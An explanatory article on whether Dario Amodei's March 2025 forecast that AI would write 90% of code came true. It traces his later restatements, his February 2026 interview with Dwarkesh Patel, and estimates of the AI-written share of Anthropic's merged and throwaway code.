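# Did Dario Amodei stand by his AI coding predictions in his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel?

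## What had Amodei predicted about AI coding before the interview?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a cofounder of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In March 2025 he forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview in which Amodei said that the 90% forecast had come true in at least some places. By then he had restated it several times, and his versions differed in whose code they covered and how much of the work he credited to AI.

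Amodei worked as a researcher at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research and helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic. He made the coding forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, where he also explained the reasoning behind his forecasts. He and his colleagues had noticed that models with more computation and more data got better at all kinds of cognitive tasks, along trends steady enough to extrapolate. In 2019 the models could barely produce a coherent paragraph. Based on these trends, he expected them to match Nobel Prize winners across a range of fields within two to four years of the event. His coding forecast applied the same reasoning over a shorter period.

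### What it means for an AI to "write" code

Programmers have used AI to write code in two ways. In the older one, a model inside the text editor suggests the rest of a line or function, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. In the newer one, the programmer gives a task to a tool such as Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, weeks before the forecast. Fortune (2026) calls Claude Code "agentic", meaning it can carry out work by itself. The user describes a task in ordinary language and may never type a line of code. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program or its tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

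Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. So when an engineer says that Claude wrote something, it usually means that a person chose the task and Claude wrote the code.

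Not all of that text ends up in a product. Programmers who work together normally change their shared codebase through pull requests, which are proposals that colleagues can review before merging them. Merged code is the code that has been accepted into the codebase, so it excludes a script that someone runs once to reformat a file or an experiment that someone runs and deletes. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, counted his output in pull requests in January 2026, when he posted that he had shipped 22 in one day and 27 the day before, all of them Claude's work (Fortune, 2026).

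The distinction matters because the AI-written share, the percentage of lines of code that an AI model produced, can vary widely depending on which lines are counted. For example, if a team merges 1,000 lines in a week and Claude wrote 600 of them, the AI-written share of merged code is 60%. If Claude also wrote 3,000 lines of throwaway scripts that week, counting them raises the share to 90% (3,600 of 4,000 lines) without any change to the team's product.

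Ryan Greenblatt's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research in October 2025, proposes a sensible rule for which code to count. It counts the kind of code that a company's human employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories. It excludes the large amount of practice code that a model generates during training, but includes extra code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing experiment results. Because this extra code counts, AI can raise its share just by adding to the total, even if humans write as many lines as before.

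In March 2025, Amodei gave a percentage and a date, but he did not specify the unit he was counting or what total the percentage was of.

### The forecast of 10 March 2025

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reprints one of the first press reports, a Business Insider story from a year earlier that places the event "on Monday", which was 10 March 2025. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, hosted Amodei. In a question about jobs, Froman asked where Amodei stood between a future in which people can do many more things than they can now and one in which everyone sits on the sofa collecting a basic income.

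Amodei expected a complicated mixture that would depend partly on policy. After talking about curing diseases, he returned to employment, said he had "a fair amount of concern" about it, and used programming as his example. His next sentence has four parts, which are not equally important.

Amodei called coding one of the areas where AI was making the most progress. He said he and his colleagues were finding that "we are not far from the world" in which AI "is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" in which AI writes "essentially all" new code.

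The 90% claim is firm. "I think" marks it as opinion, but "we'll be there" commits him to an outcome within a stated window. The twelve-month claim is weaker, because "may" commits him only to a real possibility. He gave no probability for either. Earlier in the evening he had put his confidence in a broader forecast, about models on the level of Nobel laureates, at 70 or 80%, but that figure shouldn't be applied to the coding claims.

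The phrase "is writing" refers to new code being produced at a given moment. The forecast does not cover software that people had already written, which AI could not have replaced in six months.

Counted from 10 March 2025, Amodei's 90% prediction was for between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and his prediction about essentially all code was for 10 March 2026.

Amodei immediately qualified the forecast, but most later quotations left the qualification out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he added that "the programmer still needs to specify" the conditions of the task, the overall app, the overall design and how the new code should work with code that others have written, and to use some common sense about whether a design is secure. As long as humans had to supply these pieces, he thought AI would make them more productive. He attributed this to comparative advantage,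 the economic principle that people keep useful work by specialising in whatever they are relatively best at. His forecast was therefore compatible with every programmer keeping a job even if AI wrote 90% of the code. Anthropic's later finding about who decides what in a Claude Code session looks much like this division of labour.

He did not expect that arrangement to last. He said, without giving a date, that "all those little islands" would eventually "get picked off by AI systems", until AI could do everything that humans can.

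Press reports shortened the forecast within days. Business Insider reported that AI "could be writing all of the code in our software in a year", which kept the hedge but led with the less firm of his two claims. Three days after the event, Fortune published *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) with a photo caption that dropped the hedge, stating that Amodei said AI would be writing all code by the same time the next year. Anyone who knew the forecast only from such summaries would have thought he had firmly predicted that AI would write 100% of code by March 2026, when his firm prediction was 90% by September 2025.

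### Whose code did he mean?

Amodei never said whose code he meant, and readers still disagree about whether the forecast was about Anthropic or software in general. The difference matters a lot because a company that builds a coding model can use it sooner and more heavily than a bank or a hospital can.

The main evidence that Amodei meant Anthropic is his phrase "what we are finding", which presumably describes what his own staff see. This reading also makes his views more consistent. In July 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, that progress in the underlying technology is easier to predict than when companies will use it. If he believed that, he should have been wary of predicting what programmers worldwide would be doing in three to six months.

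But the words around the forecast mostly suggest that he meant the whole field of programming. He introduced it as a remark about "coding, programming" and did not mention Anthropic's engineers in the passage. He was answering a question about employment across the economy. He spoke of "the code" and "the programmer" without tying either to a company, and he ended by saying of AI's advance, "I think that will happen in every industry". "What we are finding" fits easily with this reading, since he could have been describing evidence from Anthropic and then making a prediction about the whole field.

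Amodei's own paraphrase seven months later also supports the reading that he meant code in general, not only Anthropic's. In the October 2025 conversation that Redwood Research transcribed, he recalled predicting that in six months AI models would write 90% "of code", again without saying whose code, and then named the places where this had happened. If the forecast had covered only Anthropic, he could have said so, and he would have had little reason to mention other companies.

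Journalists generally took the forecast to cover all code. The Information described it as being about "90% of all code". A TIME newsletter from September 2025 said Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and that this had been "proven incorrect". Redwood Research tested the forecast against Anthropic alone, but called this the charitable interpretation and thought it would also be reasonable to apply the forecast to all professional software engineering.

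Amodei's wording clearly favors the general reading, since the Anthropic reading requires adding a phrase like "at our company" that he did not use. The general reading is not certain, because he was speaking off the cuff and some people who followed the remark at the time took it as a claim about Anthropic. "All code" also has to be narrowed, since nobody counts every line that students and hobbyists write. The most natural version is something close to "the code that professional programmers produce", which makes the prediction far harder to fulfill than if it covered only Anthropic's code.

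### How the claim changed from July 2025 to January 2026

| Date | Setting | What AI does | Whose code or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | Writes 90% in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all in twelve | Not specified |
| 30 July 2025 | Big Technology Podcast | Writes, or has a part in, the majority | Anthropic's |
| September 2025 | Public remarks | Writes "70, 80, 90%" | Anthropic's |
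| October 2025 | Dreamforce conference | Writes 90% | Anthropic's and that of some companies it works with, then "many teams" |
| 20 January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Does most or all of the job in six to 12 months | Software engineers' |

Amodei made the July statement about six weeks before the window for the 90% claim closed. Kantrowitz had asked whether returns from building larger models were diminishing, and Amodei offered coding as evidence that they were not. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that the majority of the code at Anthropic was by then "written by, or at least with the involvement of" a Claude model, and that various other companies had made similar statements. This is much weaker than 90%, because a majority can be anything over half and "involvement" includes code that a person wrote while a model completed the odd line. Few people would say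 that an AI wrote that code. Amodei did not mention the March forecast in that answer, so the remark was not a formal progress report, but it is still the best indication of what he was prepared to say while the window was open. It suggests that he did not yet think the figure was 90% even at his own company.

In September, when the six months were up, Amodei brought up his prediction. Redwood Research quotes him as saying that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He added that he had said something like this three or six months before, and that people had thought it false because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers.

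Since March, Amodei had narrowed his claim to Anthropic and replaced a single number with a range. The low end of that range, 70%, fell short of the 90% he had forecast. At 70%, humans would still write 30% of the code, three times their share at 90%. Redwood Research suspected that Amodei had only a vague sense of the true figure and had described it in a way that made his forecast look more accurate.

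His remark about firing engineers was partly fair. He had said in March that programmers would still have work to do, so anyone who judged the forecast by Anthropic's headcount was testing something he had not predicted. But TIME, in its newsletter of the same month, described the forecast in terms of code, without mentioning dismissals, and still called it wrong.

Amodei restated the prediction most strongly in October, at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference. He told Marc Benioff, the software company's chief executive, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with" it was "absolutely true". Benioff asked whether he meant that the model was now writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei said that it was "on many teams", though "not uniformly".

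So the claim shrank twice in the space of a minute or so. Amodei began with a forecast about code in general and declared it true of Anthropic and some unnamed partners. Under one follow-up question, Anthropic became many of Anthropic's teams. These are different quantities. If half the teams at a company get 90% of their code from AI, and the other half, writing as much code, get 40%, the company as a whole stands at 65%. An average of 90% with some teams below it requires other teams to be above it, and Amodei did not say that any were. (Whether 90% was accurate for Anthropic at the time is a separate matter, and Redwood Research thought it was not.)

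The correction was less widely reported than the original claim. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used the company-wide figure in its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, and changed "many teams" to "most teams" in the text. Redwood Research blamed such reports on Amodei, who had made the sweeping statement first and never plainly withdrew it.

By January 2026, Amodei had moved on to a broader forecast. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* (2026) dates it to 20 January, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, where he shared a stage with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked whether he still expected a model that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate, by 2026 or 2027. Amodei said he did not think that timeline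 would be far off. He said he had always imagined that models good at coding and AI research would help build the next generation of models, which would speed up the work again.

He then said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, which the Forum produced with speech recognition software. They let the model write it, then edit the result and do "the things around it". He added that a model able to do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from end to end might be six to 12 months away. Counting from the day he spoke, that meant between 20 July 2026 and 20 January 2027.

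This forecast has a later date than the old twelve-month claim and covers much more. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write essentially all of the code while a programmer still decided the goal, the design, how the code fit with other people's code, and the security. The new forecast covers an engineer's work from end to end, which includes those tasks. He had expected AI to take them over eventually, without saying when, and now he expected it within a year. The scope had also widened again. He cited some engineers at Anthropic as evidence, but his forecast was about what software engineers do, with no company named.

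He also hedged this claim more heavily than anything he had said about the 90%. He said "I think", "I don't know" and "might" before making it, and "most, maybe all" left unclear how much of the job he meant. He was even more cautious about what would follow, because AI could not speed up every part of the loop, and he mentioned chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model. Hassabis agreed that coding was among the easier kinds of work to automate, because people can check whether the output is right, but he suspected that AI still lacked one or two ingredients for the most creative kinds of science. IBTimes UK reported in its headline that the whole profession might disappear within a year. In the answer behind that headline, Amodei talked about what a model would be able to do and did not say what would happen to the engineers.

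The Patel interview came out on 13 February 2026, 24 days after Davos. The deadline for the 90% claim had passed five months earlier, and the deadline for the twelve-month claim was 25 days away.

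## What did he say about those predictions in the interview?

Amodei told Patel that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", and that people had mistaken it for a forecast about jobs. He said nothing about whether the twelve-month forecast was on course. He also made new forecasts, this time about AI doing all of a software engineer's work, and explained why he expected its effects to take a while to spread.

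The subject came up in a part that begins about 12 minutes into Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had asked why Amodei thought human-like AI was one year away rather than ten. Amodei said he was most confident about tasks where someone can verify the result, such as coding. Patel doubted that this was enough to automate software engineering, because engineers also do things that are hard to verify. He gave Amodei's long memos about his vision as an example. Amodei replied that writing those memos was part of the company's job, not the software engineer's. He then said, "We're already almost there for software engineering."

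Patel asked "By what metric?" and pointed out that compilers already write all the lines of software. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers once wrote those instructions themselves, so if you counted only lines, you could say that compilers automated all of programming decades ago. Compilers made programmers much more productive, but people still had to decide what the software should do and write it in a programming language. Patel wanted to know how much more productive AI had made programmers, not just how many lines it wrote.

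Amodei said he agreed, and that people had "repeatedly misunderstood" his predictions about code. He recalled forecasting that AI would write 90% of the lines of code in three to six months, though he had not specified lines in March 2025. "That happened," he said. But he did not say when, and the forecast would have been wrong if it happened after the six-month deadline.

He immediately limited the claim to "some places", namely Anthropic and "many people downstream using our models", although his original forecast had no such limit. His claim about Anthropic, however, was less qualified than in October, when he told Benioff that the figure held on many teams but not uniformly. "Many people" could mean thousands of programmers who get 90% of their code from Claude, even if AI wrote a small part of the code produced worldwide. Amodei's statement could therefore be true even if his forecast,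 read as a claim about code in general, was false.

He then called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", and said people had thought he meant that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He did not answer Patel's question about productivity at this point. He estimated that coding models gave a total speedup of 15–20% only later, when Patel brought up a study in which AI had slowed programmers down.

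### Amodei's spectrum

Amodei listed five steps between those two claims to show how far apart they were. Suppose a team at an online shop has to write 1,000 lines of code to let customers get refunds.

| Step | What it means for the refund project |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the code | Claude writes 900 lines. An engineer writes the other 100, perhaps the ones that connect to an old payment system. |
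| AI writes 100% of the code | The engineer writes no code, but still sets up a test copy of the shop, checks that refunds work and explains the change to colleagues. |
| AI does 90% of end-to-end software engineering tasks | Claude also sets up the test copy, tries out refunds, fixes what fails and writes the memo. The engineer does the few tasks that Claude can't. |
| AI does 100% of today's software engineering tasks | Claude does everything the engineer used to do on such a project. The engineer might manage a dozen projects at once. |
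| Demand for software engineers falls by 90% | The shop wants one engineer where it used to want ten. |

Amodei said that going from AI writing 90% of the code to 100% makes "a big difference in productivity", but he didn't explain why. One likely reason is that an engineer who writes the last 100 of 1,000 lines has to understand the other 900 well enough to fit them together, and Claude has to wait in the meantime. If AI writes all the code, the engineer can have several agents working at the same time.

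The steps measure different things. The percentages of code measure how much of the text AI writes, the percentages of end-to-end work measure what share of tasks it completes, and the last step measures how many people employers want to hire. AI could write all of a company's code while every engineer there still had a full day's work.

It is also unclear how much Amodei counted as end-to-end work. When he first went through the spectrum, his examples were compiling, setting up clusters and environments, testing features and writing memos. Much later in the interview, Patel asked whether "end-to-end" included setting technical direction and understanding the context of a problem. "Yes. I mean all of that," Amodei said. This is a much higher bar, because an AI that can test refunds may not be able to decide whether the shop should replace its old payment system first. Patel called the broader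 version "AGI-complete", meaning that an AI able to do it would have artificial general intelligence, or roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

Amodei did not think that engineers would be out of work even when AI could do 100% of today's tasks, because they could move on to "new higher-level things" such as managing. When he repeated the spectrum later, he added that AI would eventually do those new tasks too. He denied that his March 2025 forecast was of a 90% fall in demand for engineers, but in the same answer he said he thinks that fall will happen, without giving a date. People who believed he expected most software engineering jobs to disappear were right about his opinion, although his 90% figure meant something else.

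### The farming comparison

Amodei told Patel that his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a similar spectrum for farming. Early in the Industrial Revolution, better ploughs made farmers more efficient at some parts of their job. Then machines such as the seed drill and the threshing machine took over whole parts of it. Farmers did a shrinking share of the work, but what they still did produced more, so their wages rose and perhaps their numbers did too. Farm employment fell steeply only once machines such as tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the figure is now in the low single digits.

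The essay also covers the case where machines do 90% of a job. Suppose a field takes ten hours of work and machines take over nine of them. A farmer can then work ten fields in the time one used to take, and produce ten times as much. If people want ten times as much food, nobody has to lose a job. But if they want only twice as much, two of every ten farmers can produce all of it.

This supports Amodei's point that automating 90% of the work is different from needing 90% fewer workers, but it doesn't show that the jobs are safe. That depends on how much more of the product people want. Amodei was more reassuring in October 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that he told Benioff that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", or possibly more. That would require companies to want a lot more software.

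In the essay, Amodei mostly contrasted AI with farming, writing that he would bet "pretty strongly against" AI following the same course. One of his reasons is that AI companies look for gaps in what their models can do and train the next model to fill them. Farmers could earn a living for generations from the work machines could not do, but programmers might be able to do so only until the next few model releases.

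Amodei also wrote in a footnote to the essay that writing all the code and doing a software engineer's task end to end are "very different things", so he had made the distinction in print before Patel pressed him on it.

### What changed from the March 2025 wording

Much of what Amodei told Patel is consistent with what he said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, where he listed work that programmers would still have to do. But he made that work sound smaller at the Council, where he called it "these small pieces". In the interview, the same sort of work made up most of a "long spectrum" that began at 90% of code. It's reasonable to call 90% a weak criterion if so much of the job lies beyond it, but the audience in March 2025 would have thought that AI was about to do most of a programmer's job.

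He also got the date wrong. He told Patel that he had made the forecast "about eight or nine months ago", but it was eleven months old when the interview came out. It can't have been much newer when they recorded the interview, because Amodei mentioned how much revenue Anthropic had added in January. He probably just misremembered, but the mistake is in his favour because it moves the end of the six months from 10 September 2025 to November or December.

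AI coding changed a lot for some people in between. According to Fortune, Boris Cherny wrote in late January that Claude had been writing all of his code for "two+ months", or since roughly November. That was about two months late by the real date of the prediction, though it would be close to the deadline by Amodei's dating.

Amodei didn't return to the twelve-month forecast in the interview. He mentioned "100% of code" only as a step on the spectrum, and he didn't say whether anyone had reached it. When Patel remarked that Amodei expected the move from 90% to 100% to happen fast, Amodei replied by talking about how quickly AI spreads through the economy. He came closest to addressing the forecast when he said that some engineers at Anthropic don't write any code.

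Amodei neither defended nor withdrew the twelve-month forecast. Two weeks earlier, Cherny had put the AI-written share of code across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". If Amodei agreed, he could have told Patel that the forecast had already come true at his own company. He may not have done so simply because Patel didn't ask about the forecast and it wasn't due yet.

### Had people misunderstood him?

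Some press coverage linked the forecast to job losses. In the week of the forecast, Fore wrote in Fortune that it "could kill thousands of jobs", under a headline about AI coming for developers' jobs. Ticong (2025) wrote in *AI vs. Developer Jobs*, on the technology site eWeek, that Amodei predicted AI would take over software completely within a year, "eliminating junior developer roles". Amodei had not mentioned junior developers in his answer.

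Amodei was partly responsible for reporters linking his forecast to jobs. He had made it in an answer about jobs, so it would have been odd for them to leave that out.

Other early coverage kept the two subjects separate. Entrepreneur described coding as one key component of a software engineer's job and cited developers on Reddit who estimated that it took up about half their time or more. But it mistakenly omitted Amodei's "may" when it reported that AI would write every line of code within a year. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, disagreed with Amodei that week about how much code AI would write. Fore quotes him as expecting 20–30%, "not 90%".

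By September 2025 journalists were checking whether the forecast had come true, and their main objection was about code:

- The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, because it estimated that AI was writing far less than 90% of all code.
- ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared the forecast with the AI-written shares that Google and Microsoft had announced, which were around a quarter to a third. It discussed developers' fears for their jobs separately.
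- Futurism's *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said* put its verdict, "Not even close", directly under a headline about 90% of code. It also misquoted the forecast, saying that Amodei thought AI could be writing essentially all code in three months, when he had said twelve.

Redwood Research also objected to a percentage, the share of Anthropic's merged code written by AI. Greenblatt agreed that people often misinterpret Amodei, but his example was people omitting the word "may" from the twelve-month forecast, not confusion about jobs.

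Some coverage didn't clearly separate the two subjects. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quoted the 90% forecast and then discussed both how programmers use AI and the falling number of junior engineers. Amodei may also have heard the claim about firing engineers in conversation or on social media, where it would be hard to count. But people who published verdicts on his forecast usually argued that AI was writing less than 90% of the code. Pointing out that AI could write 90% of the code without replacing 90% of engineers doesn't address that objection.

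His complaint better fits the coverage of his Davos forecast, which was different from the 90% one. Fortune (2026) summarised the Davos forecast as engineers being "six to 12 months from being obsolete". Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, wrote that Amodei believed they "may soon be an extinct species". Like the IBTimes UK headline, both turned a forecast about what AI can do into one about whether engineers will have work.

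### His new forecasts for coding

Amodei gave Patel two versions of a new forecast. Early in the interview he said of coding, "I think we'll be there in one or two years", and added that there was "no way" AI would not be capable of end-to-end coding in ten years. Later he said "we may get to the point in a year or two" where models can do software engineering end to end. He was discussing this later, more hedged version when he told Patel that he included technical direction.

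Amodei was nearly certain about his ten-year forecast, but he allowed for about a 5% chance that some disruption would delay AI by a decade, such as an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories. That leaves about a 95% chance that AI can do end-to-end coding by 2036. He gave no probability for it happening within one or two years.

He was slightly less sure about AI in general. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a large number of AIs that can each match a Nobel laureate. His extra doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel thought that relying on verification suggested a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalise. Amodei answered that skills were already carrying over from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones, which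 was why he was almost sure.

One or two years from 13 February 2026 is February 2027 to February 2028. His Davos forecast ran from July 2026 to January 2027, so even the earliest date in the new range is later than the last date in the old one. He might have become more cautious, but the two forecasts can also both be true. At Davos he was talking about "most, maybe all" of the work, and a model could do most of it by January 2027 and the rest a year later. He didn't mention the earlier forecast to Patel or explain the difference. (How close AI had come to doing the whole job is a separate question.)

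### Fast, but not instant

Patel asked where the "renaissance of software" was if AI was already so good at coding. He said people reported starting many projects with Claude Code, but he did not see a wave of new products and features that wouldn't otherwise exist.

Amodei's explanation was diffusion, the spread of a technology through companies and the economy after it becomes available. In his view, the models' abilities are growing exponentially, and their use is also growing exponentially but lags behind. He said Anthropic's revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, which he described as extremely fast but not instant. A big company has to get a new tool past its lawyers and its security and compliance teams. Its leaders have to see why they should spend perhaps $50 million on it, and then explain to the managers below them how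 3,000 developers will start using it.

Patel (2025) had already argued against this in December, in a section of *Thoughts on AI progress* headed "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse). He put the argument to Amodei in the interview. Companies hire people all the time, at a cost of more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI worker should be easier to take on, because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company can copy a good one. So if companies still prefer to hire people, Patel reasoned, the AI probably can't do the job yet.

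Amodei replied that diffusion was "very real" and not only a result of the models' limitations. He gave the example of Claude Code, which is easy to set up. He saw no reason why a developer at a large company should start using it later than one at a startup, yet individual developers and young startups adopt it many months earlier than, for instance, a big company that sells food.

This is a good example because both groups can use the same model, so differences in model capability don't explain the delay. But it only accounts for a delay of some months, not for why companies that have long used Claude Code still employ engineers, which was closer to Patel's point.

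Patel and Amodei disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that diffusion could cause a slight slowdown. He said he objected to the idea that AI would basically be AGI already if it weren't for diffusion. Amodei did not believe that either, and said that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Patel was backing away from his original argument here, since whether AGI exists yet is "an entirely different claim".

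Amodei's new forecasts are about what models will be able to do, so they could come true even if few companies used the models that way. The March 2025 forecast was about what AI would be writing, and AI can write most of the world's code only if most programmers use it. If big companies adopt even an easy tool many months after startups do, three to six months was unlikely to be enough for code in general. Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true in some places. He could instead have said that he had been right about the technology but had underestimated how long people would take to adopt it.

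## Was AI writing 90% of the code at Anthropic?

By the September 2025 deadline, AI was probably writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged. That share had passed 80% by May 2026. AI's share was higher at both times if you include scripts and experiments that nobody merged, and by that measure it might have been close to 90% as early as October 2025. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the forecast had come true at Anthropic. He was right about some teams and perhaps about all code, merged and unmerged, but probably wrong about merged code alone.

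### An outside estimate from October 2025

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, made the most detailed estimate from around the time of the deadline. He published it a little over seven months after the forecast and gave three figures:

- Across the whole company, AI wrote about 50% of the lines of merged code.
- On a minority of teams, AI wrote around 90% of the lines of merged code.
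- If you count all code that was at all useful, including scripts that someone ran once, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

Amodei's figure for all useful code is vague, since anything above 70% is closer to 90% than to 50%. He said it was hard to measure and that small choices about what to include could change it a lot.

Greenblatt's sources were Amodei's public remarks, a claim by an Anthropic employee at a conference called The Curve, and private discussions with Anthropic staff. Amodei had publicly given numbers higher than 50%, and the employee had said 90%, which Greenblatt called "straightforwardly false". So his 50% figure must come mainly from the private discussions, which readers can't check. He didn't say how many people he had talked to, or whether they had seen measurements or were guessing from what they saw on their own teams. He had also expected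 the forecast to fail, which gave him some reason to favour a low number.

A staff survey offers a little support for his view that the share was well below 90%. In August 2025, inside the three-to-six-month window, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They reported using Claude in 60% of their work, and most said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work.

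These are shares of people's work, so they can't be converted into shares of code. Staff most often used Claude to fix errors and understand existing code, which may produce few new lines. Claude could also have written most of the lines while people used it for only 60% of their work, if those tasks needed a lot of code. But if Claude had been writing 90% of the lines Anthropic merged, you would expect engineers to say they used it for more than 60% of their work.

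### How throwaway code changes the answer

Greenblatt's estimates of 50% and nearly 90% can both be right because AI probably writes a larger share of throwaway code than of merged code. An engineer who wants to see why a test failed might ask Claude for a script that reads a log file and draws a chart. Nobody will maintain the script, and a mistake in it would do little harm, so there is hardly any reason to write it by hand. Merged code has to work with what colleagues have written, and they may have to maintain it for years.

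Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's staff merge 10,000 lines of code in a week, and AI wrote 5,000 of them (50%). In the same week they run 40,000 lines of throwaway code, and AI wrote 39,200 of those (98%). AI then wrote 44,200 of the 50,000 lines, or 88%, even though people wrote half of the code that went into the codebase.

The result depends heavily on how much throwaway code staff ran. If they ran only 10,000 lines of it, the overall share would be 74%. They would have to run 50,000 lines, five times as many as they merged, for the share to reach 90%. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the actual ratio of throwaway to merged code.

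AI also leads people to produce more code of this kind. In the August survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work staff did with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't have done otherwise, such as building interactive dashboards or exploring ideas that would have taken too long by hand.

Greenblatt thought most people who hear a figure like 90% have merged code in mind, and possibly also unmerged code for valuable experiments. Experiments matter more at Anthropic than at most software companies because running them is a large part of how it develops its models. Leaving out all experimental code would therefore ignore real work by the company's researchers. But counting every single-use command Claude runs would make 90% easy to reach, and few people would have understood Amodei's forecast that way in March 2025.

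### Anthropic's own measurement

According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic's in-house Anthropic Institute, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging as of May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was "in the low single digits".

That starting point makes the forecast look bolder than it sounded. Amodei made it weeks after AI had been writing perhaps 3% of the lines his engineers merged. For the forecast to come true on merged code at Anthropic, that share had to grow about thirtyfold in six months. He was extrapolating from better models and a tool that had barely been released, not describing what Claude was already doing across the company.

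The two figures also make Greenblatt's estimate more believable. If the share had risen steadily from about 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026, it would have been around 45% when he wrote. The real rise was surely less steady, but 50% fits easily between the two figures.

Anthropic's leaders had been giving a higher number. TechSpot reported that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that Claude writes "90%-plus" of the company's code. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its June report that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80% covers only lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude.

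The two numbers are compatible. If AI wrote 80% of 10,000 merged lines and 98% of the throwaway code, staff would need to run only 12,500 throwaway lines for AI's overall share to reach 90%. But the numbers are easy to mix up. The Decoder's headline on the June report put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at over 90%, while the article gave it as more than 80% of the code going into the production codebase.

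### Why 80% may be too low

In the same footnote, Anthropic calls its figure conservative for two reasons. Its system for identifying the lines Claude wrote misses some of them, and some of the remaining lines are "auto-generated code" rather than written by hand. For example, programmers often use a conventional tool that turns a short description of a database into hundreds of lines of code for reading it. Such tools existed long before Claude, and their output is weak evidence of how engineers and AI now divide the work.

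As another example, suppose Anthropic merges 100 lines. Its system attributes 80 to Claude, a conventional tool generated ten, and the other ten appear to be written by people. Without the ten generated lines, Claude's share is 80 of 90, or 89%. If Claude also wrote just one of the ten lines that seemed to be human, its share is 81 of 90, or 90%.

So by May 2026, Claude may have been writing about 90% of the merged code that either a person or an AI wrote. But Anthropic hasn't said how many of the unattributed lines are machine-generated, and half is a guess. If a tenth of them were, excluding those lines would raise Claude's share from 80% to 82%.

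The correction might also need to apply to Claude's own lines. When Claude Code runs a tool that generates a large file, Anthropic's system might count the whole file as Claude's. Anthropic doesn't explain how it handles such cases. If they are common, excluding those lines would lower Claude's share.

Even by the higher figure, people were still writing about one in ten lines of merged code at Anthropic two months after the date by which Amodei had said AI might be writing essentially all code.

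### Engineers and teams that were ahead of the average

Two weeks before the Patel interview came out, journalists had two different figures from inside Anthropic for how much of its code AI was writing. Cherny said "pretty much 100%". A spokesperson said between 70% and 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code itself, as Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026).

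The spokesperson's figures are more credible. Cherny runs Claude Code, so he probably works mostly with some of its heaviest users. Yet even for Claude Code, the spokesperson's figure was 90%, not 100%. If Claude had been writing nearly all of the company's merged code in January, Anthropic would have had little reason to report "more than 80%" for May. Cherny may have been counting throwaway code too, or may just have been imprecise in a social media post.

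Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, a product announcement from around the same time, gives the same range, with "70–90% of code" across teams being written with Claude Code's assistance. This wording is looser than the spokesperson's, because it also covers code that an engineer wrote with Claude's help and then largely rewrote. But the announcement describes a cautious method for customers who want to measure their own use. The software matches Claude Code sessions with the code that programmers commit, and counts code as assisted only when there is high confidence that Claude Code was involved. Anthropic presumably counted its own code in a similar way, though it doesn't say so.

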